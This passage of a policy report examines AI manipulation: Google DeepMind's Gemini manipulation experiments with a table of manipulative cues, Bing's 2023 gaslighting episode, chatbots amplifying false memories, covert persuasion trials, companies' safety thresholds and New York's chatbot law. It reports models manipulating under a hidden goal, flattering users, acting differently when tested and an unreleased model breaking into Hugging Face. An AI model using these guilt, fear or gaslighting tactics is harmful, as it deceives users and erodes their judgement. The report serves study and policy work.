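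### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion of any kind, but Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented dietary supplements.

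The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to manipulate. In the second, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In the third, there was no chatbot, and people had cards with one-sided arguments to turn over.

After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose eight cues to count. The examples in this table are invented and concern a plan for high-speed rail.

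| Cue | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel they have acted badly | "So you'd let those towns rot?" |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates or invents a danger | "Your city will be finished in ten years" |
| Othering and maligning | Blames or disparages an out-group | "Only selfish landowners object" |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses people to fall in line with a group | "Everyone your age supports this" |
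| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or shortage | "After today it will be too late" |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is unlikely to come | "Your rent will halve" |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in other people and institutions | "The papers all lie about rail" |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines trust in one's own memory or judgement | "Your trains were never late. You imagined it" |

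Another language model searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common. The second figure is more troubling because a company that gave its chatbot an ordinary sales target would not have asked for these tactics. Both figures are approximate, since the judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

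The next table gives the share of people who had changed sides by the end, among those whose initial view opposed the model's goal. The shares are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Cards only | Model given a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when the AI was instructed to manipulate, but the extra three points of belief change could easily be due to chance. The effect on beliefs looks similar in finance. In health, the instructions made a clear difference, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it's unclear whether the cues were responsible.

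Some cues may backfire. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those who encountered maligning or doubt about their environment were more likely to. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used appeals to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A larger problem is that the study had no condition with an honest, balanced chatbot, so comparing the chatbot with cards can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation. A participant may have changed funds because Gemini explained the investment more clearly than a card could.

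Results from one topic or country were also a poor guide to results from another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and US on nearly every measure. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found a similar pattern across tasks in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, which tested six models in simulated negotiations, sales and debates. The models' rankings by how often they manipulated were almost unrelated from one task to the next, with an average correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

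It is risky to apply the Gemini results to companion chatbots, because Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they did not study. When a chatbot discussing policy tries to make people feel guilty, they can easily ignore it, but the same tactic might work on someone who thinks of the chatbot as a partner. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plans to study manipulation involving deeply held beliefs, audio and video, and says that such tests inform the company's safety threshold for manipulation.

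### Gaslighting

The philosopher Kate Abramson describes gaslighting as an attempt, conscious or not, to make someone feel that her perceptions and memories are groundless, even crazy. In Kirk-Giannini's account, which doesn't require an attempt, a gaslighter confronts the victim with a dilemma: she must either reject what he tells her or doubt her basic competence to judge such matters.

That account suits chatbots because it applies whether or not the speaker intends anything. It also explains how rapport could make gaslighting worse. Someone who relies on a companion every night may find it easier to doubt herself than to reject its word, as she easily could a stranger's.

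Two of Google DeepMind's cues are close to gaslighting. One is doubt in one's perception, which Akbulut and colleagues explicitly say includes gaslighting. The other is doubt in the environment, which discourages people from checking with anyone else but leaves their confidence in themselves intact. A chatbot that used both would leave the user with few sources of information besides the chatbot.

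The best-known case of apparent gaslighting by a chatbot is from February 2023, just after Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine. A user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film had not come out. When the user replied that their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was faulty, accused the user of behaving badly and asked for an apology. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

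This fits Kirk-Giannini's description, but the dilemma put no real pressure on the user because anyone can check the date. The insistence was a fault in an early product, and the user seems to have been more amused than shaken. It would be harder to resist if it concerned something only the user had witnessed, such as what a husband said during an argument.

Experiments on false memories suggest how this might work. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people security footage of a robbery and questioned them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false suggestion. A chatbot built on a language model interviewed some of the participants, confirming their mistaken answers and elaborating on them.

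The chatbot misled people on about 36% of those questions. People who used it formed roughly three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who took a written survey with the same misleading questions. A week later the false memories were just as common. However, they concerned details of a stranger's crime in a short video, and people's memories of their own lives are probably harder to change.

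Planting a false memory is also not quite gaslighting, which makes people lose confidence in memories that are right. The participants remained confident in their false memories. The chatbot succeeded by agreeing with people, much as the sycophantic chatbots in earlier experiments did. Training on user ratings probably discourages outright gaslighting, since few people would give a high rating to a chatbot that told them they were imagining things. But researchers have shown that developers can train language models to gaslight, and that further safety training can reduce the behaviour.

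No experiment has shown a chatbot wearing down someone's trust in their own judgement over weeks or months, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. The risk seems greatest for people who are isolated and depend heavily on one chatbot. Gaslighting a whole population would be difficult, because other people would keep confirming what the victims remembered.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

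The same ability to marshal facts can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

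People who hold conspiracy theories often know far more about them than their friends do, so a friend who argues with them may soon run out of answers or patience. A model can respond to whatever detail they raise. Waldron reports that the dialogues also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on deference to a machine. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories that are still developing.

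AI models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to doubt them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories, and both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs. Debunking still produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, and users can remove them from open-weight models.

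### Whether chatbots could manipulate whole populations

AI persuasion is a concern partly because it is cheap. The professional fundraisers in the donation experiment were generously paid at £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A model can hold the same conversation for pennies, and can hold millions at once. The conversations are also private, so opponents and journalists can't see and answer a misleading claim made to one voter as they could if it appeared in an advertisement.

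Hundreds of millions of people talk to the leading chatbots every week, so a company that runs one already has an audience it could try to persuade. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately because it was so clumsy, but they might not notice a subtler slant.

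Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this scenario. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unmodified assistant, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

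| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The secretly modified assistant had an effect barely distinguishable from zero, mainly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people who had this assistant had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40% had still seen no mention of basic income.

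Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. If the assistant influenced only people who saw a mention, then

average effect = share who saw a mention × effect on those people

so the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades far less than a sustained argument, which is what the research on dense factual claims would predict.

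Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few people hold firm views. A real company trying to change minds about abortion or immigration would probably find it harder.

Limited attention is therefore a serious obstacle to mass persuasion. In most experiments with large effects, participants had agreed to discuss politics, and Nature Asia points out that those in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the debater study five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the meantime, people hear from relatives, newspapers and rival campaigns, which can use chatbots too.

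AI political persuasion remains a concern for two reasons. First, small effects can decide close elections. The estimated effect of one percentage point would be 100,000 votes among 10 million voters, although the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Second, rival campaigns that rely on the same few models may cancel out each other's efforts, but the companies that make the models can still choose which arguments the models produce.

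The more plausible danger is a slanted answer to a question the user has asked. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and for some participants the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to raise the topic, because users were already discussing it. Such conversations will become more common as people ask chatbots more questions about candidates and policies.

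Long relationships remain the least tested part of the argument. Over the four weeks before the covert persuasion began, trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and the weekly surveys that followed showed no sign that its influence was growing. But the assistant was for planning trips and checking facts, and few people would have confided in it. Users tell a companion about their fears, family and money every day, which would give it many more opportunities to persuade them. Some beliefs can also shift without the user confiding anything. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more inclined to think AI is conscious, a subject that a relationship-seeking chatbot raises whenever it mentions its feelings.

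## How AI companies' capability thresholds treat manipulation

Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards, or even stop development, when a model reaches a capability threshold, the point at which it could help cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025, and Anthropic has no threshold for it. These thresholds suit biological weapons far better than companion apps or romance scams, because making such a weapon takes rare expertise, while almost any current chatbot can win someone's trust.

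### How a threshold works for biological weapons

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, paired levels of model capability with the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Biological weapons are the standard example of a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field, and the help must go beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

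OpenAI tests a model on five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the usual refusals. An internal group of senior staff reviews the scores and can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies. If the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have effective safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

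Capability thresholds work for biological weapons because few people can make one, a single attack could kill thousands, and a test can show whether a model supplies the missing knowledge. That knowledge also helps researchers develop vaccines, but an AI developer can block a fairly narrow set of requests without affecting most medical research.

Capability thresholds can be expensive for companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI confirmed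 that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. No company has reported taking similar measures because a model was too good at winning people's trust.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and if those changes are reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

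Google gives no figures for "substantially" or "severe" and does not list the high-stakes contexts. It calls its research on the subject "nascent" and says it may change the threshold considerably. In Google's own experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's success at manipulation in one topic or country did not reliably predict its success in another, which suggests that a precise threshold would be hard to set.

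Google's written procedure for manipulation is the same as for weapons. Google runs early tests and sets an alert level slightly below the threshold, so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches the threshold, then before a general release Google must make a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google also recommends protecting the model's weights from theft, at the same security level as for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. It argues against stronger protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. That argument is reasonable for a political campaign, which journalists and opponents have time to answer. It is less convincing for romance scams, which work by building trust slowly and whose victims may tell nobody.

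The April 2026 version also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation. Most of the harm from companion apps and scams would probably belong at this lower level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, welcomes the lower thresholds but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in the case of weapons. The reviewer also criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

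Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model to cause harm. That definition would cover a scam gang or a hostile government. It probably would not cover a lawful companion app that pleads with its users to stay, nor would it cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because nobody was misusing the model.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

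Persuasion was one of the risks OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but it is not among the tracked or research categories in the new version, published on 15 April 2025. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The five research categories cover risks that OpenAI wants to understand better, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests.

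One of OpenAI's reasons was that it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views and investigated misuse such as covert influence campaigns. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content. Another reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would continue to restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

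These reasons mainly concern politics. Labelling would not help someone who already knows their companion is an AI, and a ban on political manipulation doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a user to quit their job. OpenAI said it would keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. Nine days after publishing the framework, it began rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update. The old category would probably not have stopped the update, because it measured how persuasive a model could be, while the update changed how the model ordinarily behaved.

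*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes outside researchers' reactions to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the removal a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said it ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and people who understand little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them.

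An AI safety researcher who asked to stay anonymous defended the decision, saying that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion. He also said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and harder to define than help with a biological or cyber attack. Later experiments support his point about testing. Chatbots were far more persuasive when participants had agreed to discuss politics than when a chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the subject.

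The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, makes a stronger argument for keeping the category. OpenAI's original Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could convince "almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. Labelling content would not be enough to defend society against such a model, and people it had persuaded might not want to undo the effect. The published experiments show nothing close to this ability. But thresholds exist to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have, and keeping one for extreme persuasion would have been little burden to OpenAI.

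OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, it is doing so because of the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not because of manipulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a framework for safety cases during training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company contains, monitors and releases its models. Neither post announces a new threshold for persuasion.

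### The EU code and OpenAI's second framework

European rules have brought manipulation back into OpenAI's safety documents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but signatories must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

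For each risk, a company must describe how the harm might happen, test the model, estimate the risk and keep watching for problems after release. It must also use tiers to explain what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards each tier requires. The code gives manipulation the same formal status as biological weapons, but companies must still decide what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, apps and mass-produced content.

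The code applies to developers of advanced models, not to every product built on them, so a company that makes a companion app with someone else's model may have no duties under this part of the code. However, Samwald and colleagues ask the model's developer to consider the software it can reasonably foresee others building around the model. A developer that sells companion app makers access to its model should be able to foresee that use.

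OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU code and a Californian law. It still bases its own safety decisions on the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. It doesn't mention companionship or fraud.

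OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks, with examples of what a model can do at each. It refers to "this risk tier" in the manipulation section but describes no tiers there. It calls its approach exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This may be true of influence operations, which OpenAI can detect from the behaviour of accounts. But without tiers, OpenAI cannot determine from test results that a model needs stronger safeguards against manipulation before release.

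Anthropic has taken a third course. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of the same kinds, misaligned AI in important positions, and automated research, but none for manipulation. It leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and research on social effects, and says that separate documents deal with legal requirements. The policy does treat manipulation as a warning sign. To argue that a model will not sabotage its developers, a company might show that the model has no propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". This evidence is meant to prevent a later global catastrophe, so the policy sets no limit on the harm manipulation does to the users themselves.

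### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, which are based partly on a framework from Meta. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be net new, meaning that people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

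A biological weapon meets all five criteria. OpenAI did not publish its reasoning on persuasion for each criterion, so the judgements in this table are one possible reading.

| Criterion | Companion app | Romance-scam bot | State influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Uncertain: some users may be badly harmed, but nobody has shown that thousands would be | Passes for fraud, since gangs already use chatbots | Passes, if a campaign could incite mass violence |
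| Measurable | Fails: standard tests miss dependence | Mostly fails: nearly all models can do the friendly part | Partly passes: experiments measure persuasion, but not how many people will listen |
| Severe | Probably fails | Fails for one gang, but might pass for all scams over many years | Might pass, if it led to war or mass violence |
| Net new | Mostly fails: Replika was already in use in 2021 | Passes on cost alone | Passes on cost and scale |
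| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly fails: the company can change the chatbot, though a death is final | Mixed: victims rarely recover their money, but banks can stop payments | Mixed: an election is hard to undo, but changes in opinion fade |

None of the three clearly passes every test. The influence campaign comes closest, but only if it leads to something like a war, and it would be hard to prove that a chatbot caused it. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion therefore follows from its criteria, and critics have to argue that the criteria are wrong.

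The scam bot is excluded mainly because it doesn't meet the severity criterion. Americans reported losing a little over $20 billion to internet crime in 2025. At that rate, losses from every kind of online crime would take about ten years to reach $200 billion. Worldwide losses are larger and many victims never report theirs, but no single scam operation would come near OpenAI's limit.

Whether a scam counts as net new depends mostly on cost. Criminals ran romance scams long before chatbots, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it so cheaply. If AI cuts the cost of real scams by as much as Francis and colleagues estimate, those scams would count as net new.

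Measurement is the greatest obstacle in the case of the companion app. A question-and-answer test can show whether a model knows how to grow a pathogen, but not whether someone will become dependent on a chatbot after six months, because that also varies with the person and how they use it.

### How many small losses escape a limit

OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whether or not they come from one event. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". These figures are an example of what the definition covers, not its limit, but they show the scale of harm OpenAI has in mind.

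Suppose that *N* people each lose *L* dollars and the limit is *T*. If each loss counts as a separate incident, the total can exceed the limit without any incident doing so whenever

*L* < *T* < *N* × *L*

If a million people each lose $5,000, the total is $5 billion, five times the $1 billion limit in the Frontier Governance Framework. The harm still falls outside that framework because it is spread across many people, each of whom loses far less than the limit. Under the Preparedness Framework, the losses would be added together, but $5 billion is still far below its threshold of hundreds of billions.

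The same can happen with deaths. Suppose a change to a chatbot raised each user's yearly risk of suicide by one in a million. Among 200 million users, that would mean about 200 extra deaths a year, four times the single-incident figure. But the deaths would happen in different homes on different days, and any one of them would be very hard to trace to the change. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured such an effect.

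Whether the harm exceeds $1 billion depends largely on what counts as one incident. If a whole scam operation counts, a network that reached 25,000 people, as the dating-app studio did, would exceed $1 billion by taking more than $40,000 from each. If a faulty update counts, the incident could include all the harm it does to hundreds of millions of users. Counting by operation or update would make more sense than counting by victim, because one decision by the criminal or developer affects every victim.

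### Why ability is a poor guide

Companies could fix some of the problems with thresholds by writing them better, for example so that they add up small losses. A harder problem is that helpful and harmful uses of rapport need the same ability. If a model reached Google's manipulation threshold, Google could not simply train it to refuse, as it could with questions about pathogens. A model that refused to be kind or persuasive would be useless to a lonely person and could not talk anyone out of a conspiracy theory. Google could train the model not to invent deadlines or make people feel guilty, but that would make it less inclined to manipulate people without reducing its ability to do so.

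The ability is also widespread. The companies designed their frameworks for the most advanced models, but small models that anyone can download already hold friendly conversations and argue persuasively. When Google decides whether to release a model, it reasons that the release adds little risk if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. That argument makes sense for rare abilities, but for rapport it would justify almost any release. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, though it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

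Bogen raised a related problem with the word "frontier". Goldman and Kahn note that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A company can build a popular companion on a model that is a year or two old, so a model's age and size are poor guides to how many people it might affect.

Developers can also change a chatbot's personality without triggering new tests. Google fully assesses a model before its first public release, but reassesses later versions only if they show meaningful new abilities or much better performance. It judges this partly by scores on general benchmarks, which barely changed when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold, unless it has reason to think the new version is much more capable. Steven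 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

This exemption makes sense under the logic of capability thresholds, which concern the most a model could do under instruction, because warmth training mainly changes how a model tends to behave. But users encounter the chatbot's usual behaviour.

Testing a model cannot reveal a customer's intent, because that intent is not part of the model. A scammer and a companion app used by a widower can send the same system prompt to the same model, even though the scammer plans to ask for money.

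### The case for thresholds that leave manipulation out

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that they were never meant to cover every harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophes it considers most important. A safety team that spent its time measuring how emotionally needy a chatbot sounds might have less time to find out whether a model can help design a pathogen. Usage policies can deal with scammers and political campaigns, and consumer law can deal with deceptive products.

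This is a good argument for keeping companion apps out of a catastrophe framework, but it depends on the other protections working. Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that voluntary commitments "only go so far". Usage policies mostly target customers who misuse a model, so they don't address a company whose own training makes a chatbot flatter people. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but no launch test checked for it.

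When a company leaves a risk out of its framework, the main effect is that it can no longer use the framework to stop a release over that risk. Astra's cyber abilities triggered stronger safeguards because OpenAI had written down in advance what such abilities would require. Testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no comparable rule to rely on. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, which may do more for ordinary users than restoring persuasion to the framework would.

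Thresholds also do not fully bind the companies that set them. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their safety group. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. A manipulation threshold written on the same terms would still leave the final decision to a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model.

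### Testing behaviour and regulating use

Developers could instead test a model's propensity to manipulate. They could give it an ordinary goal, such as selling a subscription, and count how often it uses guilt or false urgency. They could also say goodbye to a companion 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count how often it objects. Such tests can be automated and are inexpensive enough to run after every update, including updates that only change the model's personality. Companies already consider propensity when they assess whether a model might undermine human control, so they could also consider it when they assess how a model treats users, without needing a new kind of safety policy.

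Propensity tests would have had a good chance of catching the April 2025 update, but they would not show whether a scammer could instruct a normally polite model to deceive people. Some models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative cues did not reliably predict changes in belief, so a low count would not prove that a model was harmless.

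Trials of long relationships measure effects on people directly. At the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, the conversations in a month-long trial of 2,000 people would cost at most £80,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, plus the cost of surveys and staff. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a month-long trial before each of GPT-4o's five major updates would have taken up five months of its first year. A company could reserve trials for substantial changes to a chatbot's manner and check smaller updates with simulated users.

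Even a large trial would probably miss rare harms. If a chatbot badly harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users would most likely include no such case. A trial would need about 30,000 users (roughly three divided by the risk) to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Yet the same risk would affect 50,000 people among 500 million users. Trials can therefore measure common effects such as attachment, but a company would have to look for rare ones after release.

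Of these approaches, usage rules deal best with a user's intent. A provider can ban fraud and covert political campaigns, then look for accounts that run thousands of dating profiles or post the same argument under many names. This is close to what OpenAI recommends for manipulation, and only this approach could stop a scammer who uses a well-behaved model. But it requires some surveillance of customers, and it can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

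A developer could also base a threshold on how people use a model rather than what it can do. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI already depends partly on whether people rely heavily on a system and give it access to sensitive assets. A company could similarly require propensity tests and a long trial once, say, a million people a week were using a chatbot for emotional support. The rule would cover old and unsophisticated models too. The company would have to classify private conversations to count those users, and the cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. But a user count would be easier to check than whether a model can "substantially" change people's beliefs.

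## Laws that regulate the relationship with the chatbot

Some new laws regulate how a chatbot treats the person talking to it, whereas AI companies' thresholds concern what a model can do. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, which bars chatbots from flattering children, claiming human emotions or posing as their friends. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. California, ten other states, the EU and China also have rules for chatbots, but most of these rules do little to protect adults from manipulative companion chatbots.

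### New York's twelve barred features

The New York State Senate's bill S9051B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its responses as the conversation continues. That includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The bill exempts businesses' internal systems. It also exempts bots for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they can't discuss anything else. A general assistant therefore isn't exempt just because a pupil uses it for homework.

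The table lists the twelve features that operators may not provide to users under 18. The examples are invented.

| Barred feature | Example of what it might cover |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character | "I miss you when you're at school" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "As your best friend, I think you should go" |
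| Presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinion or as an emotional appeal | "My favourite play is *Hamlet*" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I talk to" |
| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | "You seem quiet today. Are you sad?" |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | "How did the hospital visit go?" |
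| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | "It hurts when you close the app" |
| Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general names it in regulations | A daily "friendship score" |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praising a child for skipping meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | "Don't tell your mum about us" |
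| Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Continuing an exciting story after the child mentions self-harm |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Sexual role-play |

The first six rows cover much of what developers do to build rapport, but the evidence for restricting each behaviour varies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, chatbots that took the user's side made people less willing to apologise, which supports a limit on sycophancy. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's memory had surprisingly little effect. Both studies tested adults, so children may respond differently.

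The memory rule could also make a chatbot less safe. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, S9051B, read literally, bars the chatbot from using what she said on Monday, because the rule has no exception for safety. The rule about human characters is so broad that it seems to stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson.

### Age checks and penalties in New York

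S9051B defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but a company cannot avoid the restrictions by not asking users their age. It may provide the barred features only after using an approved method to determine that a user is not a minor, so it must give users it hasn't checked the same restricted chatbot it gives children.

New York can set the approved methods for checking a user's age through regulations. Until the regulations take effect, operators must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around and retains little data. Operators can accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information used to check age immediately afterwards, unless another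 law requires them to keep it.

Under S9051B, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot sends one child 40 flattering messages, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $1 million, depending on whether a court counts children or messages. Families can complain to the attorney general, but the law gives them no right to sue.

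### California's two laws

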